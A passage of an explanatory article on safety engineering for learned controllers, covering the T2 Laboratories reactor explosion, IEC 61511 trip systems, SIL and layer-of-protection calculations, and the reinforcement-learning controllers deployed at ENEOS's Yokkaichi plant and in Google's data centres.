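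*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the disturbance bound instead. A neural network learns, during operation, how the machine's real motion differs from the model. A statistical method called conformal prediction then estimates a bound on the network's error. In its basic form, it uses a high percentile of recent prediction errors. For 95% confidence with 100 past errors, this is the fifth largest. The filter protects against any error up to that bound, so it keeps a larger safety margin when the network predicts badly and a smaller one as the predictions improve. The network updates twice a second, the bound ten times a second and the filter's action a hundred times a second. The team flew a 38-gram quadrotor past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s, without training the network beforehand.

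For a car, this would give an error bound that adapts to the current load and road surface, replacing one that engineers took from a few test runs. But the new bound holds only with some probability, and only if the true motion is sufficiently smooth. If each bound is correct with 95% probability and the system computes ten a second, the real error will exceed the bound about once every two seconds on average. Most of these errors would be harmless because the car is usually far from its limit, but braking requires a probability much higher than 95%.

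Higher confidence requires more data. If all errors have equal weight, the method needs about 10,000 of them to give a finite bound at 99.99% confidence. Pan and colleagues give older errors less weight so that the bound can follow changing conditions, but this limits the confidence. If each error counts 1% less than the one after it, the total weight of all past errors never exceeds that of about 100 recent ones, and the method cannot give a finite bound at more than 99% confidence, however long the car drives. A filter that relies on this method alone therefore cannot both adapt to a wet road within seconds and have the very high confidence that comes from long experience.

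## A reactor explosion and the trip systems of process plants

Chemical plants usually let a controller run, seldom filtering its individual commands, until a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. A separate system then stops the process, which engineers call a trip. A 2007 reactor explosion in Florida shows how early a trip has to act and why its designers need to understand the chemistry first.

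### The T2 Laboratories explosion

T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees in Jacksonville, made a petrol additive in a 9,300-litre reactor. At 1:33 pm on 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the energy of about 640 kg of TNT. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), the explosion killed four people at the plant, including a co-owner, and injured another 32, most of whom worked at neighbouring businesses.

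In the first step of the process, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound in a solvent called diglyme, giving off heat. The operator normally heated the mixture to about 149°C, then turned the heating off and let the reaction warm it further. At about 182°C, the operator started the cooling program, which injected water into a jacket around the reactor. The water boiled and carried heat away as steam.

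On the day of the explosion the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague phone the owners about a cooling problem. One of them, a chemical engineer, went to the control room and then to the reactor, told an employee that he expected a fire, and waved people away. He went back to the control room, where the explosion killed him and the operator.

The investigators concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause, although they did not establish which part had failed. A single blocked pipe or stuck valve could have stopped the cooling water. T2 ran its cooling system parts until they broke, and the operator had no immediate access to the backup water stored on site.

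Laboratory tests of the recipe showed why the loss of cooling was so destructive. Above 199°C, a second and more violent reaction began between the sodium and the solvent. At its peak, the temperature rose by 1,300°C per minute and the pressure by 2,200 bar per minute. The reactor had a maximum working pressure of 41 bar and a rupture disk, a plate that bursts to release pressure, set at 28 bar. At the peak rate, the pressure would climb from 28 to 41 bar in less than 0.4 seconds. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that once the second reaction had begun, a disk of any size set at 28 bar was unlikely to save the reactor. A disk set at about 5 bar would probably have saved it, because it would have opened during the first reaction and let the liquid boil off, removing heat and reactants.

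### Why the point of no return comes early

The reactor's visible limit was its working pressure of 41 bar. As with the braking car, the accident became unavoidable before the reactor reached that limit, at 199°C at the latest. This is only 17°C above the temperature at which T2 started cooling.

The point of no return also depends on the equipment available. Below 199°C, restoring the cooling water or venting at 5 bar could still have saved the reactor. T2 had no vent set that low and no backup water ready, so its point of no return may have come as soon as the cooling failed permanently.

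Reactors have such a point because heating and cooling grow differently with temperature. Many reactions roughly double their speed with every 10°C, while the heat that passes through a wall grows only in proportion to the temperature difference across it. Take an imaginary reactor that runs at 180°C and produces 100 kW of heat at that temperature. Water boiling at 100°C in its jacket can remove up to 2.5 kW for each degree of difference. At a temperature T, the reaction produces 100·2^((T − 180)/10) kW, and the jacket removes at most 2.5·(T − 100) kW:

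| Temperature | Heat produced | Most heat the jacket can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 180°C | 100 kW | 200 kW |
| 190°C | 200 kW | 225 kW |
| 192°C | 230 kW | 230 kW |
| 200°C | 400 kW | 250 kW |
| 210°C | 800 kW | 275 kW |

Below 192°C, full cooling can bring the temperature back down. Above 192°C it cannot, and the gap widens with every degree.

Suppose the vessel can withstand 250°C and holds about 4 tonnes of liquid, which takes 10,000 kJ to warm by one degree. If the cooling stops completely at 180°C, the temperature passes 192°C after about 14 minutes and 250°C after about 24 minutes. During the last ten minutes the vessel is still within its limit, but turning the cooling back on no longer helps. A trip that starts emergency cooling must therefore act well below 192°C. The emergency cooling has six and a half minutes to reach full power if the threshold is 185°C, but only 45 seconds if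 it is 191°C.

### The layers of protection

IEC 61511 is the international standard for trip systems in process plants. *Functional Safety* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2009) reproduces the first edition of the standard's main part unchanged. IEC (2026) lists the second edition, published in 2016 and amended in 2017, as current.

Under the standard, the first choice is a process that is safe by design, for instance because the vessel never holds enough material for a dangerous runaway reaction. For the risk that remains, plants use several layers of protection, each of which should work even if the others have failed.

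The innermost layer is the normal control system, which holds the temperature where the operators want it. Learned controllers, such as the one ENEOS Materials runs in a Japanese chemical plant, belong in this layer. If the temperature drifts too far, an alarm alerts an operator, who can intervene by hand. The next layer is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves and carries out the trips. Relief valves and rupture disks then release pressure mechanically, without electricity or software. The outermost layers, such as walls that contain a spill and plans for evacuation, reduce the harm once something has escaped.

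According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, T2's main defences were a computerised control system, an operator who watched it, and the rupture disk. The investigators mention no separate trip system.

A trip must be able to bring the process to a safe state. For a reactor with a continuous feed, closing the feed valves may be enough, because the reaction then runs out of material. T2's reactor already contained all the sodium for the batch, so closing valves would not have stopped the reaction. A trip would have needed to open an emergency water supply or vent the vessel early.

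Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns in its guidance on control systems that such active measures depend heavily on utilities like water and power, which must be as reliable as the rest of the trip system. For exothermic reactions, it also recommends detecting the failure as directly as possible. For example, a flow meter in the cooling pipe can reveal a blockage that a signal showing the pump is running would miss. According to the standard, some processes are safe only while something keeps controlling them, a difficulty that also applies to vehicles in traffic.

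### How reliable the trip must be

The standard grades each safety function by safety integrity level, or SIL. If a function has to act no more than about once a year, its grade depends on the probability that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often or continuously, the grade depends on its rate of dangerous failures.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation |
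|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, close to the 8,760 hours in a year, so they roughly agree for a function that has to act once a year. According to the standard, safety functions that control a process continuously and SIL 4 functions are both rare in process plants. The standard advises companies to avoid SIL 4 functions by making the process itself safer or adding other layers of protection.

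To find the level that a trip needs, engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis, or LOPA. They start with an event that could lead to an accident and multiply its frequency by the probability that each layer fails. Suppose the cooling of the imaginary reactor fails 0.2 times a year, the operator fails to respond correctly one time in 10, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. Without a trip, the reactor would explode

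0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year

or once in 5,000 years. If the company's target is one in a million per year, the trip may fail on at most 0.000001/0.0002 = 0.5% of demands, which is in the SIL 2 range. The grade alone is not a sufficient requirement, because a trip that fails on 0.9% of demands is also SIL 2 but would miss the target by a factor of 1.8.

Now suppose that the parts of the proposed trip together develop dangerous faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, that nothing reveals these faults in normal operation, and that technicians test the whole trip once a year. A fault then stays hidden for half a year on average. The average probability that the trip is out of order when needed is

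10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044

or 0.44%. The design passes, but with little to spare. Testing every two years would double the figure to 0.88%, which is still SIL 2 but no longer good enough for this reactor.

A failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour is hard to achieve for a complete trip system. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by a functional safety industry group, uses a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for one shut-off valve with its actuator and solenoid. With yearly tests, that valve alone would fail on 0.92% of demands. The workshop's example therefore has two valves in series, either of which can stop the flow.

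If the valves failed independently, both would be stuck on about 0.01% of demands. But in the example, one failure in ten has a cause that disables both valves, which raises the figure to about 0.1%. Shared causes account for about nine tenths of the risk that remains with two valves. The complete trip, with three pressure sensors and duplicated electronics, fails on 0.13% of demands. This rises to 0.34% under the more cautious assumptions that the sensors have more failures in common and that the yearly test misses some faults, such as a valve that closes but leaks.

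### Keeping the trip separate from the controller

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the controller and the trip of the imaginary reactor share one thermometer, which starts to read too low about 0.009 times a year (10⁻⁶ per hour). The controller then cools too little, the trip does not react, and the operator sees a normal temperature. Only the relief valve is left to prevent an explosion, so this fault alone causes 0.00009 explosions a year, almost 90 times the target. If the trip has its own thermometer, the same fault in the controller's thermometer adds only about 4% to the 0.2 demands a year that the trip has to handle.

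The standard therefore prohibits using a part of the trip for normal control if that part's failure would both upset the process and disable the trip, unless an analysis shows the overall risk to be acceptable. An ordinary control system must be separate enough that it cannot compromise the trip, although the two may exchange information. There must normally also be a manual way to operate the trip's valves without going through its logic. Once the trip has made the process safe, it must normally keep the process in that state until someone resets the trip.

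Independence also depends on things that a diagram of the control loop does not show. HSE lists shared power supplies, cable routes and maintenance staff, and warns that duplicate processors of the same type are extremely vulnerable to failing together. In products that combine control and safety, both programs may run in the same processor. The 61508 Association (2023) notes that software tools can help keep the programs apart, but that their independence is harder to demonstrate.

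This separation makes it feasible to use a learned controller in a hazardous plant. The trip compares a thermometer reading with a threshold and opens a valve, so engineers can analyse it without knowing anything about the neural network. Unlike the safety filter in a car, it needs no learned component to detect the hazard. The standard lets engineers claim a risk reduction of less than a factor of 10 for an ordinary control system, whatever its design. It also forbids them to assume that such a system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years.

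Independence must also cover access to the software. Under the standard, access to reprogram the non-safety functions must not make it possible to cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. This matters more for a learned controller if its operators retrain it often. No update to the controller may change the trip's threshold or logic.

However, the controller still affects the analysis through the number of demands it creates. If a learned controller caused one extra dangerous temperature rise every five years, the total would double to 0.4 a year, and the trip could be allowed to fail on at most 0.25% of demands. The design that fails on 0.44% of demands would then be inadequate, even though the trip had not changed. HSE asks companies to support the assumed failure rate of a control system with experience from similar applications, reliability analysis or industry data. There is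 little such experience with a new kind of controller, and HSE says that using a learning system for direct process control should be considered novel.

### What the failure probability leaves out

The figure of 0.44% covers random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks as it ages. Individual failures are unpredictable, but their rate across many similar parts is fairly stable. The standard distinguishes them from systematic failures, which result from a mistake in the specification, design, software or operation. Repairing the faulty part does not remove a systematic failure, and every copy of a wrong program contains the same error. According to the standard, systematic failures cannot be quantified statistically because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

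It deals with them mainly by prescribing working methods. A company must carry out a hazard analysis, write down what each trip has to do and how fast, check each design stage against the previous one, and control later changes. The requirements are stricter at higher SILs. These methods make mistakes less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much, so a SIL 2 trip is not proven to have a failure probability below 1% when all causes are counted.

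T2's failure was largely systematic. The company sized the rupture disk for the hydrogen produced in normal operation, and there is no evidence that it considered a runaway. A perfectly reliable disk, one that burst at exactly 28 bar every time, would still have been useless. Giving the disk the usual credit in a layer-of-protection analysis would have made the plant look 100 times safer than it was.

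T2 had several opportunities to find the mistake. One of its owners had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre laboratory reactor, which needed no cooling. If the production reactor had the same shape, it would have had only about 1/21 as much wall area per litre to lose heat through. The laboratory tests also never went above 193°C, 6°C below the temperature at which the second reaction starts. Three of the first ten production batches heated up unexpectedly. Each time, T2 adjusted the recipe and procedures instead of stopping to investigate, and it later increased the batch size by a third. A design consultant had recommended a formal hazard study, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that T2 carried one out.

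Every error that a neural network learns is also systematic, because the same input produces the same wrong output in every copy. The failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour for valves and sensors therefore has no direct equivalent for a learned controller. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, the standard from which the process industry's rules derive, addresses artificial intelligence.

### Shared causes and optimistic credit for operators

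Layer-of-protection analysis became common at British fuel depots after December 2005, when petrol overflowed from a tank at Buncefield, north of London, and the vapour exploded. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined 15 such analyses from depots for HSE in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. Many did not show that their layers were independent, and often the same level gauge or controller appeared in more than one layer. Most also assumed, without evidence from the site, that operators would miss one alarm in 10.

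In 11 of the 15 analyses, two of the layers were a high-level alarm and a second, higher alarm, both of which relied on an operator to respond. If each layer fails one time in 10, multiplying the two puts the chance that both fail at one in 100. But if the same person responds to both alarms and is asleep, overloaded or out of the room, both layers fail together, so the true figure may be closer to one in 10.

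Among the inputs, the estimated frequency of events that could start an overfill ranged from once in about 4,000 years to 12 times a year. Differences in how many deliveries depots receive can hardly explain a factor of about 50,000. Only one analysis tested how sensitive its conclusion was to an assumption. Some analyses also counted low staffing twice, to argue both that nobody would be near an explosion and that an explosion would be unlikely to kill anyone.

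Industry and regulators responded with detailed guidance, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), which accepts the method but requires evidence for the numbers. For example, analysts can take credit for a check by a second person only if a written procedure requires it, it is independent and effective, and there are records that an auditor can inspect. Even then, according to the guidance, the check may reduce errors only slightly.

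The problem persisted in some later analyses. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes a depot where one operator read a tank gauge and another confirmed the level by dipping the tank. The company assumed an error rate of one in 1,000 for each operator and multiplied the two rates to get one in a million. If the second operator accepted one in 10 of the first operator's errors, the joint rate would be one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. HSE's specialists also considered one in 1,000 very low for either operator alone. However, Chambers and Pearson report that companies were supplying more evidence than before, although its quality still varied widely.

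In defence of the method, most of the analyses that Chambers and colleagues reviewed still recommended better overfill protection, which the reviewers thought sensible given the doubtful inputs. The method also shows exactly where a number comes from, so a reviewer can challenge it, and this is a good reason to keep using it. However, the multiplication does not reveal when two layers share a cause.

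Credit for operators needs particular care. HSE considers an operator failure rate of one in 10 typical for a well-designed system, and one in 100 the best achievable with exceptional care. T2 could not have justified even the one-in-10 figure, because the procedures in use on the day of the explosion had no emergency instructions for a cooling failure. Earlier versions had told operators to open the water supply and bypass valves fully. If the imaginary reactor's operator received no credit, the reactor's trip would have to fail on no more than 0.05% of demands, which would require SIL 3 instead of SIL 2.

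### The cost of spurious trips

A trip system can also fail by stopping a healthy process, for instance when a solenoid burns out and a valve closes. This is called a spurious trip. It leaves the process in its safe state, but the plant loses production and has to restart. Starting up and shutting down can be hazardous, and the standard requires companies to assess those hazards. The standard also warns that individually safe actions can be dangerous in combination, as when several units release gas to the same flare at once. Companies must therefore specify a maximum rate of spurious trips for their safety systems.

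Measures against dangerous failures can make spurious trips more common. In the data that The 61508 Association uses, a valve assembly has 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ safe failures per hour. If each of these closes the valve, a single valve interrupts the process about once in 29 years, and two valves in series about once in 15 years. One interruption in 15 years is a small drawback for one function, but a plant with 100 such pairs would have nearly seven interruptions a year from its valves alone.

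Voting among sensors can reduce both false trips and missed trips. If any one of three thermometers can cause a trip, each false high reading stops the plant. If two of the three must agree, a single faulty thermometer can neither stop the plant nor prevent a necessary trip. Voting does not help if all three have the same fault, such as a wrong calibration.

The threshold involves a similar compromise. Lowering it from 191°C to 185°C gives the imaginary reactor almost six more minutes to recover, but leaves a margin of only 5°C above the normal temperature. A learned controller that saves energy by running the process hotter would use up part of this margin and cause more trips, even if it never lost control.

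Frequent spurious trips also tempt operators to switch the trip off. HSE asks companies to authorise, record and review every such override. If operators disable the imaginary reactor's trip for one week a year while the plant is running, its average probability of failure on demand rises from 0.44% to about 2.4%, which lowers the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

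## Learned controllers in a chemical plant and in data centres

In January 2022, a learned controller began operating two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, and it was still operating them more than four years later. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belongs to ENEOS Materials, which the oil group ENEOS created in April 2022 from a business it bought from the chemical company JSR. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems, supplied the controller. In its own market survey, Yokogawa found no earlier case of AI directly setting the valves of a chemical plant.

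### Two valves that needed an operator

The valves belong to a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances around it, so the column needs steady conditions. Its heat comes partly from steam, which is expensive, and partly from other processes' waste heat, which saves money but varies. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yokogawa-sponsored coverage, operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, trying to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

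Most of the process already ran automatically. The standard industrial controller, called PID, adjusts a valve according to how far a measurement is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing. Advanced process control (APC) adds a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond, and uses it to adjust the targets of the PID controllers. Yokogawa (2022) writes that PID works poorly with several disturbances at once, and that APC works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in the raw material. At Yokkaichi, rain or snow could suddenly cool the column. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, production staff say they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the existing control system and APC.

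The published accounts don't describe those attempts, so it is hard to tell whether a better conventional controller would have worked. ENEOS chose the column because conventional control had failed there. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in its production technology department, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that the company did not want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well.

### How FKDPP learns from few trials

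Yokogawa developed its algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The algorithm is attractive mainly because it needs few trials, and each technique it is named after helps reduce that number.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a value Q(x, u), the long-term reward expected after taking action u in state x, and then switch to whichever action has the highest estimate. With little data the estimates are poor, so the controller can jump from one bad rule to another. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, built on dynamic policy programming, which penalises each update according to how far it moves the new controller from the old one. In its simplest form, the result is

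π_new(u | x) ∝ π_old(u | x) · exp(η·Q(x, u))

where π is the probability of choosing an action and η sets the size of the change. Suppose a controller has five possible valve movements, each with a probability of 20%, and one of them has an estimated value 1 higher than the rest. With η at 1, the probability of that movement rises to 40%, and with η at 0.1 it rises to only 22%. An algorithm that always picks the highest estimate would go straight to 100%, even if the estimate was a fluke.

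The kernel is a formula for how similar two situations are. The algorithm keeps a selection of past samples and estimates the value of a new state and action as a weighted sum of its similarities to them, instead of fitting a neural network. Cui used this method to teach a robotic hand to unscrew a bottle cap, a task with 32 state variables and 625 possible actions. Its drawback for safety is that, with the usual bell-shaped kernels, a state unlike any sample has a similarity close to zero to all of them. Every action then has an estimated value near zero, so the estimates are no help in choosing between actions.

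"Factorial" means that the algorithm chooses a movement for each valve separately instead of comparing all combinations. Two valves with five movements each have 25 combinations, but ten valves have nearly 10 million. Choosing separately reduces that to 50 options. The Nara group and Yokogawa introduced this step in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018), using a simulated plant. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) then presented an algorithm, also for a vinyl acetate process, that keeps improving even when its settings are badly chosen.

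A test on real equipment gives a better idea of what such a controller can do. Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, used the kernel algorithm without the factorial part on three water tanks, each draining into the next. The controller had to hold the lowest tank at 30% full by adjusting a valve above the highest one, so each movement took a while to have an effect. Every two seconds it could change the valve opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points. For a level L in per cent, the reward was

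R = 0.1 · (30 − |L − 30|)

Each trial began with an empty tank and lasted 200 steps. After 30 trials, or about four hours, the learned controller brought the level to within 5% of the target in 82 seconds, compared with 208 seconds for PID. The learned controller needed four readings per step. With only one, it never settled reliably, probably because a single reading doesn't show whether the water is rising or falling.

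The learned controller was faster but less accurate. After settling, its level averaged 31.4%, while PID averaged 29.96%. The comparison somewhat favours the learned controller, because Takami and colleagues tuned the PID controller with a 1942 method that tends to cause overshoot. The reward does not include a limit on the level. It is highest at 30% and is zero for both an empty tank and one that is 60% full, so a designer concerned about overflow would have to prevent it in some other way.

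### From a simulator to the real column

The controller could not learn on the column itself. The water-tank controller made 6,000 valve movements while learning, starting with nearly random ones. At one movement every 15 minutes, 6,000 movements at Yokkaichi would take about two months, during which the column would produce a lot of unusable butadiene and might become dangerous.

Yokogawa therefore built a simulator of the column and trained FKDPP in it. *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, written by a Yokogawa vice president for Chemical Processing, says the training took about 30 trials. Engineers then compared the controller's proposals with live data and with past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions.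 If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team went back to training.

For the next six months, the controller only made suggestions. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. At one suggestion every 15 minutes, they would have had about 17,500 suggestions to review. According to Control Global, Sakura said this long review reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the controller.

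This test is sensible and easy to run, but it cannot fully predict how the controller will behave on its own. When an operator rejects a bad suggestion, the column never reaches the state that the suggestion would have led to. The operators therefore see how the controller acts only in states reached through actions they approved. They learn little about whether it would recover from its own mistakes, because those mistakes first affect the column when the controller takes over the valves.

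When the controller took over on 17 January 2022, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier", as Sakura put it. Fixed rules limited the controller's commands. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active. Interlocks block an action or stop equipment when set conditions are not met. Operators could also switch the controller off and return to normal control.

The design follows a pattern that Japanese regulators had already described. In March 2021, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) and other government bodies published a collection of examples for judging the reliability of AI in plants, including one on this project. That example requires that the controller's output stay within the equipment's permitted operating range, that a separate mechanism can overwrite the output using fixed logic, and that interlocks and alarms work independently of any learned component. The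 controller is trained only on simulated data, but the example also specifies testing with a year of data from the real column.

The guideline behind these examples is meant to complement normal plant safety studies. FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* explains how to combine an assessment of an AI system with HAZOP, in which a team works through possible deviations from normal operation and their consequences. The Yokogawa and JSR managers who started the Yokkaichi project had met on a committee that worked on the guideline, so they knew its requirements well, but their project was not an independent test of it.

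### What the companies measured

The first run lasted 35 days and ended when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. The companies had agreed beforehand that at least 30 days entirely under AI control would count as success. Control Global reports that no operator took over during that time and that all the butadiene met its specification.

One staff member at the plant told Yokogawa that several operators had phoned him during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody stopped it, and there turned out to be no need to. But the off switch protects a plant only if operators feel free to use it, and counting a trial's uninterrupted days gives them a reason to hesitate.

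The controller restarted after the maintenance and ran for most of the following year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it stayed stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C between seasons, and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS then adopted it permanently. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, through further shutdowns, and ENEOS had attributed no problems to the model. Japan's industry ministry, METI, which subsidised the project, had expected it to save about 70 person-days of work a year.

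The 40% saving is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a footnote, so it does not apply to the whole plant. The baseline was also manual operation, and part of the saving may have come from adjusting the valves more often. A comparison with a well-tuned conventional controller would show how much was due to learning, but no such controller was running on this column.

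It is also unclear how well one trained model worked after the plant changed. Yokogawa says the same model remained usable after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as evidence of robustness. *"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa's later account, says a new and more stable version began running in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, engineers had revised the controller before it ran on the modified plant.

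In their accounts, the companies leave out the numbers that matter most for safety: how often the fixed rules changed a command, how often an alarm or interlock acted, how many suggestions operators rejected during the six-month review, and how often anyone has switched the controller off since. A plant could report four years without a problem whether the rules corrected the controller often or never. If they corrected it once a week, it would have issued about 200 commands outside its permitted range in that time, and the good record would be largely due to the rules. If they never corrected it, the record would be better evidence about the controller, but no evidence about whether the rules work.

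The staff seem to rely on the safeguards too. When Yokogawa asked whether they had worried about an AI running the plant, they said no, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could always return to normal control. They were also building a new model to hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%, and planned to go back to the old model if the new one failed.

### Google's data centres

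In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave recommendations on cooling to the operators of Google's data centres. In August 2018, it announced that its system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, then chose the combination with the lowest predicted use that met its safety constraints.

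This controller ran in the cloud, so DeepMind had to plan for bad commands and a broken connection. The software checked each action against the operators' limits, and the data centre's own control system then checked it against a separate list of limits before carrying it out. If the controller broke a limit or the connection failed, the local system took over with conventional rules. Operators could also end AI control at any time.

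DeepMind also had the software estimate its confidence in each possible action and discard those with low confidence. This can rule out settings that are within the permitted range but are bad choices in unusual weather, for which the network has little data. The Yokkaichi example in FDMA's collection has no comparable requirement. But another example in the collection, a plant controller by ENEOS's parent company and the AI firm Preferred Networks, has to indicate when the plant is outside the range of conditions it was trained on. FDMA lists false reports of familiar conditions as an error to keep below a set level. The confidence estimate is itself learned, so it can be wrong in the situations where operators need it.

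DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30% after nine months, up from 12% at the start. It had restricted the controller to a narrow operating range and acknowledged that this reduced the savings.

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues (2022) worked with the equipment maker Trane to apply the approach at two sites outside Google. In live trials, they cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. They said the main difficulties included evaluation, learning from recorded data and staying within constraints. Jim Gao, who had worked on the Google system, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells learned controllers for cooling data centres.

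Learned control is easier to make safe in data-centre cooling than in a chemical reactor. If a data centre gets too warm, servers slow down or switch off, which costs money but seldom endangers anyone. Conventional cooling control is also already installed and can take over at any time.

### Later plants and learned simulators

Yokogawa has since turned FKDPP into a product, and its later customers include the Saudi oil company Aramco. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes an installation in which the trained controller again works through the plant's existing control system. In this newer procedure, a deep-learning program generates the simulator from two years of operating records, whereas the Yokkaichi simulator, according to Yokogawa, came from the plant's design information.

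This should save a lot of engineering work, but it weakens the safety evidence. A simulator based on physics and design data can make reasonable predictions at temperatures the plant has never reached, whereas one fitted to operating records is least reliable near the limits, where the records contain little data. The simulator's errors would then affect what FKDPP learns, and testing the controller in the same simulator would not reveal them. The stage in which operators check its suggestions on the real plant therefore becomes more important.

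Reinforcement learning can also tune a plant's conventional controller rather than replace it. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025), a review, covers both approaches and emphasises the need for safety constraints in research and in use. With a learned tuner, a familiar PID controller still operates the valve, although bad tuning can make the controller unstable.

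### When to switch a controller on

At Yokkaichi, people used engineering judgement and six months of observation to decide when the controller was ready. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, try to replace part of that judgement with a statistical test. For each trained controller, the result is to deploy it, reject it or abstain. If the test abstains, a conventional controller runs the process.

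The user first writes a "deployment contract", which lists the conditions the controller must handle, such as sensor noise, delays and drift, and how likely each is. In the experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressful. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the conditions.

The test then searches for the boundary between the conditions a controller can handle and those in which it fails. It simulates conditions that are likely under the contract and whose outcome is uncertain, rather than spreading the simulations evenly. This took 152 simulated runs per controller, compared with 185 for the best alternative and 280 to 320 for two others.

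A neural network turns the results into an estimated risk p. To correct for errors in p, Jang and colleagues use conformal prediction, the same family of methods that Pan and colleagues used to bound the errors of their drone model. They take 500 other controllers that they have already tested. Each safe one receives an error score of zero, and each unsafe one a score of 1 − p, which is large if the network underestimated the danger. The 451st smallest score becomes the correction q, and the rule is

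deploy if p + q ≤ 0.05, reject if p > 0.05, otherwise abstain

If the new controller comes from the same source as the 500, there is at most a 10% chance that it is unsafe and the test still clears it for deployment.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the 10% bound applies to all controllers tested rather than to those deployed. It would still hold if the test deployed 200 out of 1,000 controllers and half of those 200 were unsafe. If fewer than 50 of the 500 controllers are unsafe, q is zero and the correction has no effect, so the bound holds mainly because unsafe controllers are rare. If 50 or more are unsafe, the test cannot deploy anything unless the network gave all but 49 of the unsafe controllers a risk of at least 95%.

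Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper machine and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements and 12 controls. The results were better than the guarantee. On average, 4.4% of the deployed controllers were unsafe, and the test gave a definite result for 88.6% of all controllers. For the best alternative, these figures were 8.6% and 79.8%. Without the option to abstain, the unsafe share rose to 16.4%, so that option accounts for much of the benefit.

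The definition of failure is lenient, however. Each run's score is 1 minus a weighted sum of three terms: the rate of limit violations, a measure of the worst outcomes, and the time needed to recover. A run fails only if its score is below 0.8, so one in which all three terms are 0.15 scores 0.85 and passes. If the violation rate is the share of time outside the limits, the paper machine could spend 72 minutes of an eight-hour run outside them and still pass. This may be acceptable for the moisture of paper, which is one of the limits in the experiment, but it is clearly unacceptable for a reactor that explodes above a certain temperature.

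The results also depend on the contract matching actual conditions. When conditions differed from it by 10%, the unsafe share rose from 4.4% to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the unsafe share in the 30% case to 9.2%. These results come from simulation, and Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running the controller in parallel, without giving it control, before relying on the test.

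Robust model predictive control, the type of conventional controller that takes over when the test abstains, was itself unsafe in 11.2% of cases by the same measure. The plant therefore needs its trip system whichever controller is running.

### What the envelope can and cannot guard

In the column and in the data centres, the learned controller optimises energy use within an operating range that conventional systems enforce. As with a trip or a car's safety filter, nobody has to prove that the controller itself is safe, and the limits on its commands can be very simple.

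A fixed range for each valve is simple, but it is not a control-invariant set, because a harmless setting can become dangerous if it lasts. For example, a column might hold 10 m³ of liquid at the bottom and have an alarm at 12 m³. If the controller holds a valve at a permitted setting that lets in 1 m³ an hour more than flows out, the alarm goes off after two hours, although every command was within its range. Limits on commands therefore have to be combined with alarms and trips that monitor the level itself.

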